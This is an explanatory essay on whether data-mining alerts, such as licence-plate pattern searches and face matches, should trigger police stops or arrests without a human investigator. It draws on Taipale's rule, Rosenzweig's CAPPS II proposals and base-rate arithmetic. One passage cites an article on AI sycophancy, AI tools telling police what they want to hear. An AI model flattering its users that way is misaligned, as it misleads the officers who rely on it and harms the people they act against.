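# Should data mining ever trigger police action without a human investigator?

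## What does it mean for data mining to trigger police action?

Data mining is the use of software to find patterns, links or classifications in large stores of records. Police forces, border agencies and intelligence services use it to pick out people, vehicles and bank accounts that may deserve attention. When the software flags one, its output is called an alert. For more than twenty years, lawyers, engineers and civil-liberties groups have argued over what an alert should be allowed to trigger. One position, the no-automatic-action rule for short, is that an alert may start an inquiry but may not by itself trigger a significant adverse consequence, meaning a serious effect on the person flagged, such as a stop, search, arrest, travel ban or frozen account.

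In March 2022 police in Westchester County, New York, pulled over David Zayas because his car had turned up in a search of 1.6 billion licence plate records for journeys that resembled drug runs. Brewster reported in Forbes that the grey Chevrolet was unremarkable in looks and speed, and that officers who searched it found 112 grams of crack cocaine, a semiautomatic pistol and $34,000 in cash. Zayas eventually pleaded guilty to a drug trafficking charge, according to The Auto Wire's *AI Is Analyzing Driving Patterns To Profile Criminals*. The suspicion was correct in this case, but the case doesn't show how many innocent drivers fitted the same pattern.

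### From records to the roadside

A police stop triggered by data mining begins with records. Zayas's lawyers, Gold and Thaxter (2023), described in *David Zayas’s Motion to Suppress All Evidence Stemming from the Warrantless Search* a county network of 480 cameras that read about 16.2 million license plates a week and kept two years of readings, each with a time and place. The cameras recorded every passing car, whether or not anyone suspected the driver.

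The next step is to build a model, a description of what suspicious records look like. The National Research Council's *Data Mining and Information Fusion* (2008), part of a study of counterterrorism and privacy, describes several ways to do this. Experts can write rules from experience, such as looking for people in regular contact who buy toxins or parts for explosives that their jobs do not require. Software can also learn from labelled examples. That works well for airport baggage, because inspectors open the bags and see which ones held forbidden items. A third method is to look for anomalies, meaning behaviour that differs from a person's own past or from that of comparable people. The Council's example is a group of unrelated travellers from one foreign country who book seats on the same flight with no return ticket. An analyst would first have to estimate how often that happens innocently.

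Most of these techniques give each case a score or a rank rather than sorting people into guilty and innocent. Somebody then has to choose the cut-off above which a case becomes an alert. The Council presumed that this choice would depend on resources, so an agency with staff to check fifty cases a day would set a higher cut-off than one that could check five hundred. Some searches return every vehicle that fits a description, without scoring them.

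In Westchester the model was the officers' own idea of driving "consistent with interstate narcotics trafficking". Gold and Thaxter did not know the exact search terms when they wrote their defence motion, but by their account the police singled out two trips. On one, the car passed south through Scarsdale at 12:44 in the afternoon and north through Yonkers at 3:31. Officers then checked more data, some of it from the same camera network, and put the plate on an alert list. When the car next passed a camera, a sergeant told a patrol officer, who followed it and pulled it over. The motion was written to get the evidence thrown out, but its account of these events draws on the government's filings.

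People can be involved at almost any point in this chain. Those who choose the records, write the model or set the cut-off make decisions about everyone in the database at once, while only someone between the alert and the action can make a decision about this driver. The National Research Council expected people to set the thresholds and then to check the selected cases "prior to any actions". One reason for the second check is that software can find a pattern without showing what it means. Seifert (2006) made that point with air tickets in *Data Mining and Homeland Security*, a briefing for the US Congress. Buying a ticket shortly before departure may correlate with income or education, but the cause may be a job that requires sudden trips, or a sick relative.

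### What counts as data mining

Some official definitions of data mining are much broader than others. In 2004 an advisory committee to the US Department of Defense defined it as any government search of "one or more electronic databases of information concerning U.S. persons", which includes an officer looking up a single name. *Data Mining* (2004), a survey by GAO, the audit office of Congress, used a narrower definition: techniques that "uncover hidden patterns and subtle relationships in data" and produce rules for prediction. Data mining in this narrower sense was already common. *Government Data Mining* (Cate 2008) cites a figure from the survey of 122 pattern-based efforts, running or planned, that used personal information.

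Congress also defined data mining narrowly in a 2007 reporting law. The U.S. Code's *Federal agency data mining reporting* provision covers programmes that look for "a predictive pattern or anomaly indicative of terrorist or criminal activity" and excludes searches that start from a specific individual. This definition affects which programmes are disclosed to the public. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had little to disclose under the law because the intelligence agencies said they relied on "link analysis", which starts with a known or suspected terrorist and works outwards through that person's contacts.

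A broad definition of data mining is better for deciding what an alert may set off, because either kind of search can lead to a wrongful stop. The Constitution Project's *Principles for Government Data Mining*, written by a bipartisan committee, uses a broad definition that includes any use of computing to find relationships, classifications or patterns in large amounts of data. The kinds of search still need separate names because they go wrong in different ways.

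A subject-based search starts from a known person or item and looks for related records. For example, detectives who have a suspect might search a database for that person's earlier arrests, known associates or recent travel, as they once did by telephone and on foot. A pattern-based search starts from a model of suspicious behaviour and looks for people who fit it. The Constitution Project gives the example of a money-laundering unit that feeds details of past financial crimes into a system, which then searches banking data for accounts with similar features. NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, describes a version that uses plate readers, in which an officer assumes that a certain way of driving indicates crime, then searches the movements of every driver in the database for a match. In *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*,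 an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2026) calls this a move from investigating suspicious vehicles to "generating suspicion" where there was none.

A simpler method is to match records against a list, without any model of behaviour. A plate reader compares each passing plate with a "hot list" of stolen cars and wanted people, and an airline check compares each passenger's name with a watch list. According to the National Academies' *Illustrative Government Data Mining Programs and Activity*, a planned US airport system, CAPPS II, would have used government and commercial databases to assess the risk that each passenger posed. The government abandoned it in 2004 for Secure Flight, which officials eventually confined to comparing a name, and optionally a birth date and sex, with a terrorist watch list. A list match can fail because the camera misreads the plate,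 two people share a name, or nobody removed an entry after the owner recovered the car. Even when every record is correct, a pattern match can fail because the theory behind it is wrong or because innocent people also fit the pattern.

These categories overlap. Cate observed that a search that starts with one suspect and spreads to the suspect's contacts, and then to their contacts, comes to resemble a pattern search as the links grow weaker. The Zayas stop combined two kinds of search. A pattern search first drew attention to the car, officers then put its plate on a list, and the alert on the day of the stop was an ordinary list match. The value of such a match depends on the reason for the entry, but an officer at the roadside cannot tell from the match alone whether the car was listed because someone stole it or because of where it had been.

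### Reasonable suspicion, probable cause and warrants

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and courts have decided how much evidence police need for each kind of intrusion. A brief stop requires reasonable suspicion, which must rest on specific facts that suggest crime and not on a hunch. An officer who sees a man try the door handles of several parked cars at three in the morning probably has reasonable suspicion. An arrest or a search warrant requires probable cause, a higher standard that means a fair probability of crime or of finding evidence. If the same man breaks a car window and climbs in, the officer has probable cause. Both standards require far less proof than a criminal conviction.

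A warrant is a judge's advance written permission for a search or an arrest. It requires probable cause, not a higher degree of suspicion. The judge decides beforehand whether the facts an officer has sworn to amount to probable cause, a decision the officer would otherwise make alone.

Both standards ordinarily require individualised suspicion, meaning grounds for suspecting a particular person rather than a group the person belongs to. Pattern-based searches fit this requirement poorly because they start with a type of behaviour and only then identify a person. But in traffic stops, police often don't need to defend the pattern. Dindial and Berkowitz (2025) of the ACLU explain that courts allow a stop whenever an officer has probable cause of any traffic violation, even if the real aim is to investigate something else. An officer who has received an alert can therefore follow the car until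 the driver commits a violation, such as failing to signal, and then stop it.

### How serious, and how much of a person

The consequences of an alert range from slight to severe, and the law's demands rise roughly in step.

| Consequence | Effect on the person | What US law usually requires |
|---|---|---|
| Closer look | An analyst checks more records, and the person seldom finds out | Nothing for most records police already hold; a warrant for some others, such as a phone's location history |
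| Questioning | An officer asks questions, and the person may walk away | Nothing |
| Stop | The person may not leave for a short time | Reasonable suspicion, or probable cause of a traffic violation |
| Search | Officers go through a car, a bag or a home | Consent, or else probable cause, and for a home usually a warrant too |
| Arrest | Police take the person into custody | Probable cause |
| Penalty | A fine, a travel ban, a frozen account | Varies: a conviction for some, an official's or a company's decision for others |

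The order is rough, since freezing an account can do more damage than a ten-minute stop, even though the account's owner may never meet an officer. The top row is also disputed. Gold and Thaxter argued that a query across two years of everyone's movements was itself a search for which police needed a warrant.

A second scale measures how much a person contributes between the alert and the consequence. At the bottom, no one contributes anything. The National Research Council mentions a mild case, the credit card that stops working because recent purchases looked unusual. One step up, a person only carries out the order. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes local officers in Texas who stopped cars because federal agents had asked them to. At the next level, which is what human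 review means, a person can reject the alert after examining it and the evidence behind it. At the top, an investigator looks for evidence that did not come from the system.

Placing a real case on this scale takes some care. An officer's presence at a traffic stop is weak evidence that anyone investigated, because that officer may know only that a colleague wants the car stopped. In the Border Patrol programme, an algorithm could flag a route "for human inspection", so an agent far away may have reviewed what the officer on the road did not. The Westchester officers looked further before they listed the plate, so they did more than carry out an order. But their second look was less independent the more it relied on the same cameras.

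Neither scale settles much of the dispute alone. Few people object when software moves a file up an analyst's pile with nobody watching, and few would defend an arrest that no officer had thought about. People disagree about the cases in between, such as when a deputy makes a stop on another agency's word, or a bank freezes an account overnight and examines it on Monday. Requiring only "a human in the loop" would permit the deputy's stop, while banning every automatic effect would forbid software from declining a credit card. Consequences also tend to escalate. For Zayas, a line in a query result led to a listed plate, then to a stop, questioning, a dog and a search. Each step went only a little further than the last, so anyone who wants to require an investigator has to specify at which step.

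### Total Information Awareness

The modern argument began with Total Information Awareness, a research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops technology for the Pentagon. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people asked whether the government could have found the hijackers in advance, and in January 2002 DARPA opened an office to develop tools for finding terrorists before they attacked. The premise, as the National Academies describe it, was that terrorists must engage in certain transactions to prepare an attack, and that a search of "vast quantities of transaction data" could uncover the signs. Seifert lists the kinds of record considered: visa applications, car rentals, driving licence renewals, criminal records and airline tickets. DARPA insisted that it was building prototypes, would use only data the government could lawfully obtain,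 and would not run the system itself. Critics still objected after John Poindexter presented the programme at a conference in August 2002. DARPA renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness in May 2003, and Congress then ended funding for the programme as a whole but let unspecified parts continue in the classified budget. Police had mostly searched records starting from a crime or a suspect, but this programme would have started with everybody's records, and a match with the model could have been the only reason to look at someone. Both its supporters and its opponents therefore had to say what a match would justify. The Pentagon's advisory committee proposed safeguards in 2004 but still called data mining "a vital tool in the fight against terrorism", as ASIS International (2004) reported. In November 2025 the privacy group EPIC (2025) wrote that the programme's "ghost" had returned in reported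 federal plans for a central store of personal data.

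## Who proposed that data mining should not trigger consequences automatically, and why?

Kim Taipale, a lawyer and the founder of a research centre on technology and national security, gave the clearest statement of the rule against automatic action. Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, told the Senate Judiciary Committee on 10 January 2007 that agencies should use data mining systems only as "investigative, not evidentiary, tools". A match could justify more screening or an investigation, but it could not serve as proof of guilt, and nobody should use it "to invoke significant adverse consequences automatically".

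Suppose a search for people who bought large quantities of chemicals and rented a truck returns one name. Analysts could look at that person's other records and might learn that the buyer runs a farm. Under Taipale's rule, they could not put the buyer on a no-fly list based on the match alone.

The rule against automatic consequences was half of the first of Taipale's three principles. The other half confined data mining to threats on which there was a "political consensus that aggressive preventative strategies are appropriate", such as terrorism. The second principle was that Congress should supervise each use closely, agencies should adopt their own procedures, and courts should review the results under existing due-process law. The third was that engineers should build in software rules that limit how a system may process data, selective revelation (which hides names until someone approves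 their disclosure), and secure logins with tamper-proof records of who searched for what. Taipale wanted these features because oversight depends on them, since a judge cannot review a search that left no record.

### Where the rule came from

Taipale had first set out the rule about three years earlier, just after Congress ended funding for Total Information Awareness. The law review article *Data Mining and Domestic Security* (Taipale, 2003) listed eight principles, which the testimony later regrouped into three. In a footnote to the article's first principle, Taipale wrote that a match should not automatically lead to arrest or "black-listing" without further review "using traditional methods and procedures of corroboration".

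That wording is stricter than the testimony's. Corroboration means evidence from another source, such as a witness, a surveillance team or a phone call to the truck rental office. An analyst who only rereads the file that produced the alert has not corroborated it. The 2007 version dropped the word and allowed a match to serve as a reason for "further screening or investigation". Further screening could be another computer search, so, read literally, the testimony does not require a person to look at anything until a significant consequence is near. Even then, it only forbids the consequence from following automatically.

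Neither text defines a significant adverse consequence. The article's examples are arrest and blacklisting, not roadside stops. Elsewhere in the testimony, Taipale cited Supreme Court decisions that let officers stop travellers who fitted a profile of drug couriers, and described those stops as a basis for "further investigative actions". So Taipale may well have considered a stop part of the investigation, rather than a consequence that requires an investigation first. The no-automatic-action rule covers stops, which makes it more demanding than anything Taipale clearly asked for. This difference matters now because many recent disputes are about traffic stops.

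Taipale also recognised that an agency could use a result without arresting anyone. It might add a newly discovered pattern to its alert system, refer a suspect to the police, or ask the public to look out for someone. Taipale thought each of these uses raised its own policy questions and should have a public debate and legal safeguards before it began. Taipale conceded in another footnote that even an investigation that leads nowhere can invade someone's privacy, so agencies following the rule would still need to keep false positives low.

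Taipale did not claim to have invented the idea. Taipale quoted a 1995 European Union directive that gave people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or other significant effects that were based solely on automated processing. Lawyers generally read it as requiring human review. Taipale also cited Paul Rosenzweig, a former prosecutor who worked at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Rosenzweig had proposed a narrower and more detailed version for airline passengers in May 2003.

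### A condition for using data mining

Taipale supported government data mining on the condition that it follow this rule. In 2003 some members of Congress wanted to stop the searches. One bill would have imposed a moratorium on data mining without defining the term. Another, announced by Senator Ron Wyden, would have barred database searches for security or law enforcement purposes based solely on a "hypothetical scenario" of who might commit a crime. Taipale objected that this would outlaw existing searches for money laundering and insider trading, along with the software that picked tax returns for audit. Investigators also work from a hypothesis when they search records for a burglar's usual methods.

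Taipale also made a practical argument. Companies were already selling data-mining tools, and he thought agencies would use them whatever Congress did. If lawmakers banned the tools and then lifted the ban after another attack, he expected agencies to turn to commercial software that nobody had designed to protect privacy. He called protection that depends on a ban "brittle", and expected the end of Total Information Awareness to be a "pyrrhic" victory for civil liberties because it closed a public programme where people could have debated safeguards. His prediction that other agencies would adopt the technology has held up well. It is harder to say whether the public programme would have produced better safeguards, since it never finished.

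By 2007 the main opposition came from Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper, who argued in a paper from the libertarian Cato Institute that predictive data mining would not find terrorists and would flag great numbers of innocent people. Taipale replied that they had assumed a single search of a single database, after which everyone flagged would suffer "unacceptable consequences". He argued that in a better design, known as multi-stage screening, a first alert would lead only to a closer check, and most people would be cleared before anything happened to them.

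This reply depends on the rule. If an airline turned away every passenger flagged by the first search, the later stages would come too late to help anyone, and the Cato paper's objection would stand. It would stand even if the software were much better than the paper assumes, as long as most of the people it flagged were innocent. So anyone who defends mass screening by saying that an alert is only a first step has to accept some limit on what an alert can trigger.

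The two sides also agreed more than their titles suggest. Taipale quoted Jonas's 2006 remark that data mining could be "quite useful for triaging" when an agency had more subjects of interest than it could pursue. Jonas was describing people the government already had some reason to look at, such as those with expired visas, not the whole population. But in that example the computer decides which file an investigator opens first, which Taipale's rule plainly permits.

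### The argument for the rule

The case for the rule has four premises, though Taipale did not set them out as a formal argument: alerts are probabilistic, errors fall on innocent people, a person can weigh facts outside the data, and someone must answer for the decision. Only the last two are reasons to involve a human.

An alert is probabilistic because it means only that a record matched a pattern or passed a chosen cut-off. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) explains that lowering the threshold gives police more alerts and lets them step in earlier, but increases the number of mistaken identifications. Raising it reduces these mistakes but misses more real threats. A driver can therefore become a suspect without having done anything new, because an agency lowered its threshold.

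This is a good reason not to treat an alert as proof, but a weak argument for treating machines differently from people, because police suspicion is always a matter of probability. A shopkeeper's description of a robber, for example, may fit dozens of men. Taipale made this point against critics who thought pattern matching was inherently unreasonable. He argued that courts should ask how much a match indicates, whether or not a computer made it. A very reliable alert could then deserve more weight than a nervous witness's account.

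The second premise is that a mistaken alert harms the person flagged more than the agency. The agency loses some time, while the person may lose a flight, a job or several months of freedom, often because of an error they had no part in. Rosenzweig (2003), in *Can The Use of Factual Data Analysis Strengthen National Security?*, warned that commercial databases "may be error-ridden" and concluded that the government should not bar an American from flying on the basis of such data alone. Few travellers know which data brokers hold records about them or whether those records are right.

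Innocent people also suffer when a system misses someone dangerous, so this premise is not always a reason to wait. Taipale accepted that agencies must weigh both kinds of error and asked for ways to correct mistakes "in both directions". Which error matters more depends on the consequence, which is why the rule applies only to significant ones. If a scanner flags a suitcase, opening it takes a few minutes and could prevent a bombing, so investigating first would gain little. Jailing the owner is different, because a wrong arrest is hard to undo and police who already have the suitcase usually have time to check.

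Neither premise requires a human. If the problem is that alerts are often wrong, a second program with better data might reduce the errors more than a tired analyst would, and Taipale's multi-stage design was partly an attempt to do that. The argument for a human investigator depends on the other two premises.

One reason is that people can use facts that the database does not contain. Taipale wrote that software turns data into information, which an expert must then interpret and check against what is already known before anyone acts. The article drew on David Jensen, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, who called it a "common myth" that data mining would replace human analysts. In Jensen's experience, such systems did best on mundane tasks and left the harder ones to people. He was judging the software of about 2002. Today's systems can read documents and compare explanations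 in ways that the earlier software could not, but they can still weigh only the facts that somebody gives them.

A traffic stop in September 2025 provides an example of such a fact. An officer pulled over Grace Knowles, who was on a road trip to Florida, and told her that her plate showed suspicious travel patterns. By her account, which Stanley published, the officer thought she was lying about having been in New Orleans because the system had no record of her car there. He relaxed after she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum she had visited.

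The pamphlet was the kind of outside fact the premise describes, but it came to light only after the stop, and an analyst at a desk could not have found it. Often only the driver knows the innocent explanation for a strange journey, and police can't easily ask without stopping the car. Supporters of the rule could answer that an officer should then have some other reason for the stop, or let the car go. That position is coherent, but supporters should admit that under it some guilty drivers will not be stopped despite an alert.

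A reviewer may also make things worse. Taipale acknowledged that human analysis is prone to error and bias, and that statistical methods are better than human judgment in some settings. Rosenzweig thought automated screening could make airport searches less arbitrary and reduce the temptation to use race or religion as a sign of danger. A reviewer who overrules correct alerts on instinct, or accepts only those about people of one ethnic group, would undo that benefit. So the premise holds only when the reviewer has relevant information that the system lacks, and the time and authority to act on it.

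Some officers know too little about a system's leads to judge them. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes the testimony of a deportation officer in Oregon about a raid based on a lead from ELITE, a program that estimates where people live. The officer could decide whether to go, but he could not judge the lead because he did not know what data it had come from.

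The last premise is that someone must answer for the decision. Rosenzweig wanted a senior official to approve each no-fly flag "to insure accountability for the system". More recently, in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, an essay for the Stanford Law Review, Vagle (2026) examined what it means for police to rely on systems that lack agency. Nobody can discipline a program, or question it under oath about why it suspected a particular driver. If an officer can only say that the computer flagged the car, the driver cannot dispute the decision with anyone.

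The official who bought the machine, the engineer who built it and the commander who set the threshold all made choices, and a law could hold any of them responsible for the results. They can explain why the system flags everyone who makes a certain kind of journey, but they cannot explain the decision to stop Grace Knowles, because none of them considered it. That nobody can explain the decision seems to be the strongest of the four premises. Better software would make alerts less uncertain and mistakes less common, and might give the machine more of the relevant facts, but there would still be no person who had made the decision.

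A named officer does not guarantee accountability, though. Laperruque writes that in several recent car stops, police used "parallel construction", concealing the original source of their suspicion behind another reason. The role of the alert came out only because drivers asked questions or a case reached court. Knowles's officer first told her that she had been in the left lane too long, and a driver who hears only that can't challenge the travel pattern. For accountability, police would have to disclose the alert as well as put an officer's name to the stop. Taipale calls for a secure record of each search but doesn't mention showing it to the person stopped.

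### Access to data and action on results

Most of the other proposals from those years focus more on who may search the data than on what may happen to the person found. For example, in *The Need to Protect Civil Liberties While Combating Terrorism*, written for the Heritage Foundation in February 2003, Rosenzweig and Scardaville defended Total Information Awareness as a research programme. They grouped the criticisms of it under two headings. The first was that easier access to data would increase the government's power, and the second was that the government would gain access to data it could not lawfully see before. Neither concerned what police would do to somebody the system picked out.

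Rosenzweig and Scardaville (2003), in their *Executive Summary*, responded to those criticisms with a set of conditions. They called for approval and oversight by Congress, restricted use of the technology, no change to existing limits on access to private data, protection for political activity, penalties for abuse, and a five-year expiry date. They wanted only a small group of analysts to see the results, and they wanted the system to hide people's names until someone had judged a pattern worth investigating. They treated a large number of false positives as a reason to distrust a system, which is a test for whether to adopt it. An agency could meet all of these conditions and still arrest someone because of a match.

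By May, when Rosenzweig testified before a House subcommittee, there was a second system to consider. CAPPS II, the airport programme that the government later abandoned, was meant to give each passenger a red, yellow or green code. Red meant that the passenger could not fly and would probably face arrest. Rosenzweig repeated most of the access rules for this programme and then added several about the consequences:

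- A computer could propose a red code, but airport screeners would not receive it until a sufficiently senior official had reviewed and approved it.
- Except in "extraordinarily compelling circumstances", a red code had to rest on significant intelligence from outside the commercial databases.
- Passengers barred from flying or listed for extra screening could learn the reason and challenge it before a neutral arbiter, as promptly as possible.

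These rules specify the consequence, the reviewer, the evidence and the remedy, so an airport could follow them more easily than Taipale's general statement. They are also narrower, because advance approval applied only to red codes. A yellow code could send a passenger to extra screening without anyone having looked at the case. Rosenzweig seems to have accepted this because screeners needed results almost immediately. Screeners would see the colour but not the reasons for it, which protected passengers' privacy but also kept screeners from spotting mistakes, so the official had to do all of the human review beforehand.

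| Proposal | What it requires before anyone acts on a result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenzweig and Scardaville, February 2003 | A judgment that the pattern deserves investigation before analysts see names | What police may do once they have a name |
| Rosenzweig, May 2003 | A senior official's approval and, in most cases, outside intelligence before a no-fly code takes effect | Milder effects, such as extra screening |
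| Taipale, 2003 | Further review and corroboration before arrest or blacklisting | Who reviews, and whether a stop counts |
| Taipale, 2007 | Something more than an automatic step before a significant adverse consequence | Whether the extra step needs new evidence |

Rosenzweig's two sets of rules probably differ because the systems did. Total Information Awareness was a research project for analysts, and nobody had decided what a match would lead to. With CAPPS II the consequence was obvious, because a passenger would be standing at the gate, and people tend to write rules about action once they can picture it.

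Much of the work by later bodies also concerned access to data. A Markle Foundation task force that included Taipale proposed in 2003 that the government should follow stricter procedures to obtain more sensitive kinds of private data. The Pentagon's advisory committee did consider consequences in 2004. It wanted agency heads to state in writing, before a programme began, how the programme would affect the people it identified and why its rate of false positives was acceptable. That judgment would cover the whole programme, not each person's case. The committee also proposed court approval, but mainly to control searches of personal data. The National Research Council came closer to the rule against automatic action in 2008. It rejected the automated identification of terrorists as a goal and expected people to check the selected cases before anyone acted.

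These principles largely concern access to data rather than action against people. None of the six conditions in the Heritage summary directly limits what police may do to a person after a match, and only one of Taipale's eight principles does. That emphasis was reasonable when people feared that the government would obtain everyone's bank and travel records from private companies, but it gives less protection when police collect the records themselves. Rosenzweig proposed giving the holders of private databases a right to object. Such a right would not have helped David Zayas, because the police in Westchester County searched their own network of plate readers and needed no permission from a bank or an airline.

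Limiting what data mining could be used for, another early safeguard, would also have helped him, because the Westchester search was for drug couriers. Taipale and Rosenzweig both wanted to reserve these techniques for terrorism and comparable threats. Rosenzweig specifically opposed their use in the "war on drugs" and told Congress that CAPPS II should not become a way to find drug couriers or parents who owed child support. That limit was already weakening in 2003, when Taipale noted in his footnotes that police in Richmond, Virginia, were using data-mining software to anticipate ordinary crime. Now that police use such searches for ordinary crime, the limit on purpose no longer protects most people from them, so the rule about consequences matters more.

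### Synthetic suspicion

Recent proposals respond to systems that police already use. Laperruque, a fellow at the online publication Tech Policy Press, uses the term "synthetic suspicion" for cases where AI creates the justification for a police action. In November 2026 he urged policymakers to address the problem before it became normal. His examples include licence plate readers that flag drivers, face recognition that leads to arrests, and a Homeland Security programme that picks people for stops and searches because of their "financial activity patterns".

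Laperruque's earlier article, *Will AI sycophancy contaminate law enforcement?*, dealt with the tendency of AI systems to tell their users what they want to hear. He suggested that police might do best to pause the purchase and use of AI tools, especially those untried in less dangerous settings. At a minimum, he wanted independent review and continuous vetting. These controls could keep police from using a bad tool, but an officer with a well-tested one would still need to know how far to rely on it in a particular case.

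The National Police Chiefs' Council, which represents senior officers in the United Kingdom, has a covenant that resembles Taipale's principle. Under it, AI should support human judgment and not replace it. The University of Queensland's *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (2026) called this a step in the right direction but warned that it could backfire if officers treated the recommendations as objective truth. From their own study, not yet published, the researchers concluded that officers need to trust and mistrust the system at the same time, which is hard for an officer who has ten seconds to decide whether to follow a car.

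Synthetic suspicion raises a different concern from the one Taipale addressed in 2007. Taipale's wording rules out consequences that follow automatically. In most of Laperruque's cases, an officer was present and chose to act, but the officer's reason for acting came from the machine. The starkest case is Mobile Fortify, an app that US immigration officers use to identify people by their faces. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said officials had described a match as "definitive" and had told the committee that an officer could ignore a birth certificate if the app identified its holder as a foreigner. An officer would still decide to make such an arrest, so it could pass the 2007 test. It would fail the 2003 version, which required corroboration by traditional methods, because the officer would have disregarded evidence against the match.

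## How many innocent people would an automatic trigger reach?

Taipale gave the Senate committee an example in which a program screens all 300 million people in the United States, 3,000 of whom are terrorists, and correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of both the terrorists and the innocent people. The program would flag 2,997 terrorists and 299,997 innocent people. If every alert led automatically to an arrest, police would arrest about 303,000 people, and only about one in a hundred would be a terrorist.

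This result surprises most people because a "99.9 per cent accurate" test sounds like one whose alerts are right 99.9 per cent of the time. But the chance that the test flags an innocent person (one in a thousand) is a different number from the chance that a flagged person is innocent (99 in a hundred). The second depends on the base rate, which is the share of the searched population that is in fact guilty. The general formula is:

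share of alerts that are correct = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of guilty people the test flags, and f is the share of innocent people it flags. In Taipale's example b is 0.00001, d is 0.999 and f is 0.001, so just under 1 per cent of the people flagged are guilty.

When guilty people are this rare, catching more of them hardly improves the share of alerts that are right. A test that caught every terrorist would add only three correct alerts to the 2,997. Reducing the false positive rate, f, matters far more. For half of the alerts to be right, the test could flag only about one innocent person in 100,000, and for 95 per cent to be right, about one in 1.9 million. Searching a group with a higher base rate would also help. If one person in a hundred were guilty, 91 per cent of the same 99.9 per cent test's alerts would be right.

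### Is terrorism too rare to predict?

Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, made the same point with a medical test. They imagined a disease that affects one person in a thousand, and a test that detects 99 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy people. Testing 300 million people would find 297,000 of the 300,000 patients but also send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. That is about ten needless biopsies for each patient found, even though the disease is a hundred times more common than terrorists are in Taipale's example.

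They also doubted that anyone could build an accurate test for terrorists. Credit card companies learn what fraud looks like from many thousands of examples a year. Major terrorist incidents happen only once or twice every few years, and each is planned differently, so software has little to learn from. The National Research Council largely agreed in 2008, expecting "minimal" benefits from pattern-based searches when analysts had neither labelled examples nor a known person or event to start from. Looking for unusual behaviour instead doesn't solve the problem, because the more traits a program considers together, the more unusual everybody looks. Plenty of innocent people fly somewhere new, withdraw a large sum and call a stranger in the same month.

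Jonas and Harper gave the real-world example of a list that Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint, compiled just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Asher searched for people with characteristics he thought might suggest terrorist ties, including ethnicity and religion, and found 1,200 names. Five of them were hijackers. Jonas and Harper pointed out that more than 99 per cent of the list was wrong, even though Asher already knew who had attacked and how.

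The hindsight is a serious flaw, but the 99 per cent figure is less damning than it looks. In a list with one hijacker in every 240 names, the proportion of hijackers is tens of thousands of times higher than in the population. If somebody could have produced the list in August 2001, it would have been very useful for deciding whose files to read, though a terrible basis for arrests.

Jonas and Harper thought the government would have done better that August to pursue the suspects it already knew about. The FBI had learned that two of the future hijackers might be in the country, and it assigned the search for one of them to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The other was listed in the San Diego phone book. From those two, investigators could have followed shared addresses, phone numbers and credit cards to others in the plot.

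Taipale answered both objections. He said the steps towards an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers and buying weapons, are common enough to study even though attacks may be rare, and a program could combine a separate model for each step. Analysts could also plan imaginary attacks and work out what traces they would leave. Harper, who worked at the Cato Institute but spoke only for himself at the same hearing, argued that a useful pattern must also *not* match innocent behaviour. After the 2001 attacks, police questioned people for photographing bridges and monuments, which both terrorists and tourists do. Harper's argument seems stronger. Studying the smaller steps gives the software more examples, but most people who transfer money abroad aren't preparing an attack.

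Taipale's answer to false positives, multi-stage screening, was stronger, partly because each stage can also examine the links between people. In one of his examples, the screening narrows all frequent flyer accounts to those that several people share, and then to those with some tie to terrorism, such as a phone number that suspected terrorists had used. Analysts would investigate only the remaining accounts.

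The example also shows how close the two sides were. One of the hijackers did use another's frequent flyer number, and Jonas and Harper listed this among the clues that ordinary detective work could have found. Taipale would start with everyone's accounts and Jonas and Harper with a suspect, but both would investigate the account because of its link to someone already under suspicion.

### What a second test adds

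Taipale did not calculate how a second stage would change the numbers in the example. Suppose the 302,994 people with alerts take a second test that is also right 99.9 per cent of the time. If the two tests make mistakes independently, the second clears all but about 300 of the innocent people and still flags 2,994 of the terrorists. About 91 per cent of the remaining alerts are right. The second test's alerts are right much more often because one in 100 of the people it checks is a terrorist, compared with one in 100,000 for the first test.

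If the second test makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it clears nobody, and 99 alerts in a hundred are still wrong. A small overlap does a lot of damage too:

| Share of false alerts that also fool the second test for the same reason | False alerts left | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 300 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | About 3,300 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | About 30,000 | 9% |
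| All | About 300,000 | 1% |

The case for multi-stage screening depends on how independent the stages are, and there are two reasons to expect overlap. First, both tests may use the same bad record. The National Research Council described how hard it is to tell which entries in different databases belong to one person, since names change, clerks misspell them, and some people share a Social Security number. If a program has merged an innocent man's file with a smuggler's, every later test that uses the merged file will include the smuggler's history. Second, the same innocent activity can trigger both tests. An aid worker may travel to a war zone, wire money there and call local numbers, so separate tests of travel, payments and phone records would all flag the same person.

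Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, used a simulation to test how links between people affect the accuracy of suspicion scores. They created a thousand groups of five people, made 2 per cent of the groups guilty, and gave everyone a score that was somewhat higher on average for the guilty. They then linked each person to four others, about half of them in the same group, and averaged each person's score with the scores of everyone linked to them. An innocent person with a high score usually had innocent contacts with low scores, so the average came down. The averaged scores separated guilty from innocent better than the original scores at every possible cut-off.

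In another version, the researchers collected links only for the highest-scoring 2 per cent of people, their contacts and their contacts' contacts. This version was less accurate, but it needed complete records on only about 10 per cent of the population. That supports Taipale's claim that screening in stages can protect privacy as well as reduce mistakes.

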